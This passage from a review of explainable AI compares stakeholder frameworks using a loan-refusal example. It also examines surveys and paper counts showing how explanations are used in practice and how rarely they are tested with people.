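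**From understanding to the desideratum.** The applicant may understand exactly what went wrong and still have no loan. Langer and colleagues call a desideratum epistemically satisfied when a person can judge whether the system has the desired property, and substantially satisfied when the system has it. An explanation can enable the applicant to judge that the decision was unfair, but the lender has to correct the file to make the decision fair.

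Understanding a system can work against a desideratum. Someone who learns when a system fails may trust it less, which helps them rely on it appropriately but is bad for a deployer who wants the system accepted. In an earlier experiment by Langer and others, extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but less acceptable.

The chain is most useful for diagnosing failures. A researcher starts at the last step and works back until she finds one that succeeded. If people can already judge that a system is unfair, a clearer explanation will not help, and somebody has to change the system. If they cannot, the problem lies in their understanding, the information they were given or the method that produced it.

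This diagnosis can be difficult. In the apartment experiments, a better understanding of the small model did not lead to better reliance. Either understanding was not enough, or participants had the wrong kind, knowing what the model would predict but not when it would be wrong. If researchers can always blame a failure on the wrong kind of understanding, no result can count against the chain. They therefore need to state beforehand what people must understand, as Langer and colleagues recommend for anyone choosing a method.

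Langer and colleagues also claim that understanding is crucial for satisfying desiderata in general. This seems too strong when the desideratum is acceptance, since a polished interface can make people accept a program without teaching them anything about it. The paper illustrates the chain from explanation to understanding to satisfied desiderata with hypothetical cases, but does not test it experimentally.

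### Knowledge instead of roles

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) criticizes classifying stakeholders by role, because a role combines what people know with what they need. A category such as "consumers" of a model can contain both doctors and patients, who need different explanations because their medical knowledge differs. Dividing people into experts and novices is no better, since a novice in machine learning may know a great deal about something else.

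Their framework describes people by three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from education, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the field that the data come from, or the wider social setting. Applied to lending, the combinations might look like this:

| | Machine learning | Lending | Social setting |
|---|---|---|---|
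| Formal | How training chooses the weights | The theory of credit risk | The history of redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods |
| Instrumental | Using a modelling toolkit | Working with credit files | Using everyday recommendation systems |
| Personal | A feel for which settings work | Remembering that one paid on time | Having been refused by other banks |

The most useful thing the applicant has is their own memory of paying on time, which engineers lack. An applicant who reports that the entry is wrong has found a fault in the lender's data, so debugging is not only a goal for developers.

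Suresh and colleagues also sort needs into three levels. Understanding a model and building trust in it are long-term goals, which no single explanation can achieve. Below them are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving a model
- ensuring that it complies with standards
- deciding how to use its output
- justifying actions based on that output
- finding out how one's own data are used
- learning about a field
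- contesting a decision

The lowest level consists of tasks a person can carry out immediately, such as checking whether a particular prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. The loan officer might check whether the score is reliable before deciding whether to follow it, and the applicant's lawyer might do the same to contest the refusal.

This arrangement keeps most of the older goals but changes their roles. Debugging, compliance and discovery become objectives that researchers can study directly, while trust becomes something that may develop over time, partly through regulation.

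Suresh and colleagues classified 58 papers to test whether their terms covered existing work. Debugging appeared in 21 papers, as did justifying actions, while contesting a decision appeared in seven and finding out how one's data are used in six. Some papers mentioned persuading the user, which the framework leaves out because a company imposes that need on people who do not have it. The list therefore covers only what readers of explanations want, and a designer who works only from it could forget that whoever pays for the explanations may want them to persuade.

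The extra detail makes the framework harder to apply. Nine combinations of knowledge and seven objectives give 63 pairings, not counting tasks. Roles also matter in law, regardless of what people know. An applicant refused by a lender has a right to reasons because of that refusal, however much they know about statistics.

### The loan refusal, person by person

The accounts are easiest to compare on a single case. The table uses the roles from *Interpretable to Whom?* and adds a possible test for each person's explanation.

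| Who asks | Goal | Explanation that fits | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer (creator) | Find out whether something broke | The formula and the source of every entry in the file | Plant errors in formulas and files, and count how many engineers find and fix |
| Loan officer (operator and executor) | Follow or overrule the score | The reasons for the score and how often the model errs on similar applicants | Use old cases with known outcomes, and count good and bad advice separately |
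| Applicant (decision subject) | Contest the refusal or get a loan later | The main reasons and a change the applicant can make | Plant errors in practice files and see who challenges them; follow up people who took the advice |
| Past borrower (data subject) | Know how the lender uses her record | A plain account of the data and of what deletion would change | Ask borrowers what would happen if they had their records deleted |
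| Regulator (examiner) | Find unlawful treatment of a group | The whole model as it was at the time, and freedom to test altered cases | Supply lawful and discriminatory models, and see whether examiners can tell them apart |
| Economist (no clear role) | Learn why people default | Attributions that share credit among correlated features | Check the resulting hypothesis on independent data |

The engineer's row includes the source of each entry because an explanation of the formula alone would not reveal the mistaken identity. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) note in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that technical research mainly explains models and predictions, although people often need to know how developers collected and prepared the data.

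The loan officer's test is limited because the lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Old loans therefore provide few cases like the present one, and testing the officer's judgment on them might make it look better or worse than it is on refusals.

The choice of participants also matters when testing explanations. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students could replace doctors in some experiments because they have some of the same formal knowledge. But a test of loan explanations may be of little use if the participants lack the personal knowledge that real applicants have. Someone who has never worried about their credit record might not notice that a reported missed payment looks wrong.

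The lender needs to measure each link of Langer's chain separately for the applicant. It can check whether the letter names the missed payment, ask the applicant what the letter means, and count how many files it corrects after complaints. If most applicants understand the letter but the lender corrects few files, it probably needs a better complaints procedure more than a better explanation.

### Overlapping roles and different people

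All four accounts accept that one person can belong to several groups. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when a program advises a doctor. The doctor acts on the advice and is accountable for it, but the patient ultimately decides on the treatment.

Researchers also disagree on the number of groups. McDermid and colleagues use eight, including insurers and accident investigators. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) uses six levels of audience and states that there is no absolute truth about their number or types. McDermid and colleagues add that people in different groups can share a purpose, and that one person can have several purposes.

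Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, answer that a role describes a mindset rather than a job. They distinguish four groups (developers, operators, validators and subjects) by goals and knowledge, since people with different job titles often want the same thing. A developer who audits a model is a validator during the audit. This answer works when people change roles over time, but it helps less when one person has two goals at once. A loan officer, for example, may have to judge a score and also justify the result to the applicant. She needs two explanations, and naming her role does not determine which should come first.

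People in the same role also differ. Dhar and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to explain its predictions of which heart patients will soon return. "Clinician" covers both a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor, who may differ in their trust in automation and the time they have. The table by Dhar and colleagues lists subjects as having little technical or specialist knowledge, which is a reasonable default but would be wrong for a rejected credit applicant who builds credit models.

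One response is to keep the evidence fixed and change only how it is presented to each reader. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) presents a system for writing audience-aware narratives and separates the evidence in an explanation from how it is communicated. It cites studies in which explanations that did not suit their readers led to inappropriate reliance even though the evidence was technically correct. Müller and colleagues similarly want their surrogate and its history to serve as a shared record from which people can derive different explanations.

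A shared record would help keep the explanations consistent, but rewriting an explanation for a different reader cannot add evidence that the record lacks. If the record contains only feature attributions, the lender cannot use it to tell the applicant what income would have been enough. The lender therefore has to consider all the likely readers when deciding what to record.

### Who speaks for the applicant?

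People affected by a system seldom write the papers about it. Preece and colleagues observe that developers, theorists and ethicists produce most of the research, while users barely appear in it. Accounts of stakeholders also have little direct input from the stakeholders themselves. When a publication did not say who held a desideratum, Langer and colleagues mostly used common sense to assign it. They also suggest that psychologists could take the perspective of users and affected people, but this is a poor substitute for asking them.

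Nahar and colleagues report that end users tend not to want technical detail, which they expect not to understand. They care more about whether a model is involved, what data it uses and whether an independent party has audited it. An applicant might therefore value a regulator's audit more than a table of attributions. Suresh and colleagues recommend designing explanations with affected people, partly because those people may have a different idea of what counts as an error.

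Asking people what explanations they want still leaves the system's owner in control of what they get. Tomsett and colleagues say that owners will decide how much to explain to each role, and suggest they could limit transparency for outsiders to protect intellectual property. Dhar and colleagues warn that organisations often tell people enough to comply with a decision but too little to challenge it. The people with the most at stake then receive vaguer accounts of the model than the detailed ones given to developers.

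Tailoring makes this easier to excuse, because a lender can describe a thin explanation as a simple one. The risk is partly inherent in explaining. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that draws on Miller's work, notes that people explain things to find meaning but also to change others' beliefs or influence their actions. Even a lender with no wish to mislead has to choose what to include, and McDermid and colleagues point out that an explainer's values affect that choice.

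Suresh and colleagues raise a related objection to counterfactual explanations. Telling an applicant from a redlined neighbourhood that they would have got the loan with 3,000 more in income makes the applicant responsible for fixing the problem. An explanation that drew attention to possible discrimination would give them better grounds to challenge the refusal. The income figure could still help someone who mainly wants the loan, so a fair refusal letter may need both.

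Martens and colleagues describe a more serious case. A bank tells a woman that she would have received a loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for a smaller amount. It deliberately leaves out that the model would also have approved her if she were a man.

Linked layers or a shared record could make such omissions easier to detect, but only if someone other than the bank can inspect them. A regulator with access could compare the letter with the record and rerun the woman's application with only her sex changed. She would not have to understand the model, but she would depend on the regulator to check.

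## What explanations are used for in practice

Lists of stakeholders describe what people might want from an explanation, but not who gets one. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* by interviewing about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. Most of the explanations they heard about went to engineers, who used them to debug their own models, and few reached the people the models were used to assess.

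### Who receives the explanations

The first interviews were with about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and they hoped explanations would help. They also wanted a warning when new data drifted from the training data, reasons to give customers, and evidence for the internal audits that financial firms must carry out on their models.

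The second set of interviews covered about thirty people at around twenty organisations, and focused on how those organisations already used explanations. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. About half of the interviewees were scientists or engineers and a third were executives. The rest were professors who had advised companies.

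Engineers and data scientists were the most common audience for explanations, followed by specialists such as loan officers. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in use, five for engineers and one each for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None were for the people affected by the decisions, such as borrowers, patients or people whose posts were deleted. Feature attributions, usually Shapley values, were the most popular technique, and nobody reported using global explanations outside research.

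One company in the study helps lenders explain their credit models. Before a lender starts using a model, its risk analysts use Shapley values to check that the model relies on the same features a person would. This check could catch a pattern like the asthma rule, but it could also lead analysts to reject a true pattern that nobody had thought of. The company had also tried LIME and found that its explanations clashed with human intuition. That is a poor reason to distrust a method because, as Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, an odd-looking explanation may accurately describe a model that has learned something odd.

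Another company detects drivers' facial expressions on video. Heatmaps showed its engineers that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who smile also raise their cheeks. This helped with debugging, but the engineers could not repeat it across 100 million video frames. They had no meaningful way to average the heatmaps, so somebody would have had to inspect them individually.

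### Why explanations seldom reach the people affected

Some obstacles were technical. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow to use and often picked out the same few unusual drivers for every customer. Other organisations found that explanations conflicted with their experts' judgment, so they had an expert check each one before a user saw it.

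Organisations also had reasons to keep explanations internal. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, since an explanation can reveal information about the model or the people in its training data. Martens and colleagues add that a counterfactual can disclose a bank's confidential income threshold. Some organisations had never decided what their explanations were for. One scientist said that senior managers had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, and it sometimes became a formality.

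These interviews are good evidence about organisations already interested in the subject in 2019, but they may not represent others. The researchers also give no count for their claim that engineers were "overwhelmingly" the main audience. They define an end user as anyone who makes a decision based on a model's output, which would include loan officers, some of whom did see explanations. The finding is clearer for the people the decisions are about. Even so, it does not mean that refused borrowers were given no reasons, because American lenders had to provide them whether or not they used these tools.

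*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviews 20 studies of programs that help health workers read medical images. Fifteen did not mention explainability. Three used explanations only during development, and the other two showed them to clinicians. None tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or changed a decision because of them.

### A workshop on people outside the company

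Some of the same researchers then held a day-long workshop, which they describe in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020). The 33 participants, from five countries, included 15 machine-learning developers, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. They first tried to agree on what explainability meant, then discussed its use in finance, health care, media and social services.

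Every group's definition mentioned a particular person in a particular situation. One policymaker found the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it focused on exposing a model's workings without a clear objective. Another participant said data scientists had heard of explanation methods but were "clueless" about how to use them. Someone from a financial institution said these data scientists weren't asking for training either, because they would turn to the subject only when they had to.

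Participants also said that an explanation could reach the right person and still be harmful or useless. A tool that told people why a landlord had rejected them might mostly help brokers and experienced applicants, who would know how to adjust the next application, while disadvantaged applicants could continue to be rejected. Government officials who use a model to check whether farmers follow the rules may lose faith in it if they cannot overrule it in a particular case, even if its outputs are well explained.

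An explanation can make a model less accurate by changing what people do. Suppose a model has no data on blood pressure and uses weight as a sign of it. If the explanation attributes a patient's high risk to weight, and the patient loses weight but still has high blood pressure, the model will now underestimate the risk. One such patient barely affects the model's overall accuracy, but if doctors prescribe weight loss to everyone the model flags, the model will need updating.

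All 33 participants were there in one of the four professional roles, so nobody attended specifically as a tenant, a patient or a borrower. The workshop collected informed opinions about what outsiders need but, like most of the research on stakeholders, did not include people taking part as outsiders.

### What practitioners aim for and what they check

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed people who had used or studied explanation methods in a recent project. Of the 43 respondents, nine had used only interpretable models. The researchers excluded these nine because many questions concerned post-hoc methods, and reported on the other 34.

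Respondents could name more than one goal. Understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust were each goals for 58.8% of respondents, and debugging was a goal for 52.9%. Only three people (8.8%) mentioned complying with regulations. Half of the respondents had intended their explanations for experts in other fields and 29.4% for people with no expertise, so this group explained models to people other than engineers more often than the earlier interviews would suggest.

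Respondents had checked whether their explanations were correct in these ways:

| Check | Share of respondents (%) |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 44.1 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 35.3 |
| Ran a user study | 11.8 |
| Did not check, but expected it to be correct | 14.7 |
| Did not check and were not sure | 8.8 |

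Of the 34 respondents, 20 wanted to enhance trust, but only four had run a user study. The question about user studies concerned correctness, so some respondents may have tested trust in another way. Ease of use and good documentation influenced the choice of method for 52.9% of respondents, popularity for 47.1%, and rigorous research for 29.4%. Feature attribution alone accounted for 16 different techniques.

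When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Yet 76.5% said the method had helped them significantly or moderately. At least seven people must therefore have found the method helpful without knowing how to check its explanations. It may really have helped them, since a partly wrong explanation can still prompt a useful experiment. But their satisfaction is weak evidence of this, because the data scientists in the earlier study by Kaur and colleagues tended to overtrust tools they misunderstood.

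The sample was small and self-selected, and people who liked explanations may have been more likely to respond. Even in a random sample of 34, a figure of 44.1% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Universities employed 70.6% of the respondents and industry only 17.6%. This may explain why learning from data ranked as high as debugging, and why so few respondents mentioned regulation, which the data scientists in finance had raised in interviews with Bhatt and colleagues.

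### What researchers publish

Moshkovitz and colleagues also examined 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They date the papers to 2023 and 2024, but their detailed results include ICLR 2025. They searched abstracts for words such as "interpretable", then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, select the relevant papers and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

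By its count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. Fidelity tests appeared in 56% of the papers and user studies in 11%.

To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). That sample is too small to show how accurate the model was on any particular question, and the small percentages could be far off. If the model were wrong about user studies 12% of the time, it would report them in about 12% of papers even if no paper contained one. The 77% figure is more reliable, because errors of that size could not turn a small minority into a large majority.

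The figures also cover more than the post-hoc methods the researchers mainly criticise. Only a quarter of the papers were mainly about explaining black boxes after training, and half were about models designed to be interpretable. About a fifth were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network compute. Some of that work aims only to understand networks better. The researchers exempt such work from their criticism, and a user study would often add little to it.

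### How many papers test explanations on people?

Other reviewers have counted tests with people and reached very different figures. Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers supported their method only with examples that looked convincing. The share with quantitative tests rose slightly over that period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies included field experts, so only about one paper in twenty tested its method with them.

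*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research on counterfactual explanations only, and *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) covered only medical imaging. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) used the largest search and reported the lowest figure.

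| Count | Papers | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Keane and colleagues | 117 on counterfactual explanations | 31% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| Chen and colleagues | 68 on medical images | 4% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a general database | 0.7% |

The 0.7% figure is low largely because of how the researchers searched. From the 18,254 papers, they read only the 253 whose title or abstract contained a word such as "user" or "human" closely followed by one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Of the 237 relevant papers they read, 128 had tested explanations on people. Because the search could miss other such papers, 0.7% is a minimum. Suh and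 colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at only 7%, but the size of the undercount cannot be estimated from their search.

How often researchers run user studies also depends on their field. Researchers in human-computer interaction run them more often, but none of these counts focuses on their conferences. Machine-learning researchers may avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive. In medicine, developers have limited access to busy clinicians. When Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated their count at a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference in 2025, they found user studies in 19% and 20% of the papers. These figures are close to what Nauta and colleagues found across twelve conferences, including these two, so the lower figure of 11% does not necessarily mean that testing has declined.

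What counts as a test also matters. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies and lists expert review as the form of evaluation in 12 and a questionnaire or usability test in three. A dentist who confirms that a heatmap covers the decayed tooth has judged the explanation plausible, but has not shown that it helps anyone find decay. Suh and colleagues accepted any human evaluation, including papers that only asked people whether they thought the output was explainable. Thirteen of the accepted papers did not report how many people took part.

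### Goals first or methods first

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, conclude that researchers have worked in the wrong order by inventing methods before deciding what the explanations are for. They want researchers to begin with the problem, the person who has it, and what that person will do with the explanation. Their checklist for new papers has five questions:

1. Does the paper define its goal precisely?
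2. Could an experiment prove its claims wrong?
3. Does it test fidelity in a way that suits the goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete use, rather than a vague one such as "helps trust"?
5. Does it test the explanation with people in that setting?

They would accept an automatic measure for routine work, since human tests are expensive, but only once researchers have shown that it predicts how well people perform the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim had set the same condition for simpler tests. For instance, a researcher who wanted to judge explanations for auditors by their stability would first have to show that auditors do better with more stable explanations.

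Some researchers think tests on people are given too much weight. Nauta and colleagues report the objection that participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises methods that describe the network more accurately. Testing too early can also lead researchers to abandon a promising idea. These are good reasons to measure fidelity separately, as the checklist does, but a fidelity score does not measure whether a loan officer makes better decisions.

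Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three arguments for putting methods before theory. The first is that many existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on. They reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about the old ones. The second is that new methods can help practitioners now, while theory may take years. They accept this but think neglecting the groundwork will waste more effort in the long run, and they do not ask anyone to stop developing methods. The third is that deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep-learning researchers could measure their progress by accuracy, whereas explanation researchers have no such measure.

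The last reply is persuasive, but history gives some support to both sides. Insisting on a fixed goal might have kept MYCIN's team from turning a programmers' debugging aid into explanations for physicians. But nobody could tell how well gradient maps worked for debugging until researchers tested the maps for that purpose by planting faults.

Setting a goal first does not guarantee success either. DARPA chose its users and planned its measures in advance, and its results were still mixed. Counterfactual explanations have the kind of precise objective that Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend. Yet of the 100 counterfactual methods that Keane and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only 25 on people and had compared only seven with a rival method in those tests. In an experiment at the University of Ulm, people preferred explanations that changed two or three features to those that changed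 only one, although most designers had assumed that changing fewer features makes a better explanation.
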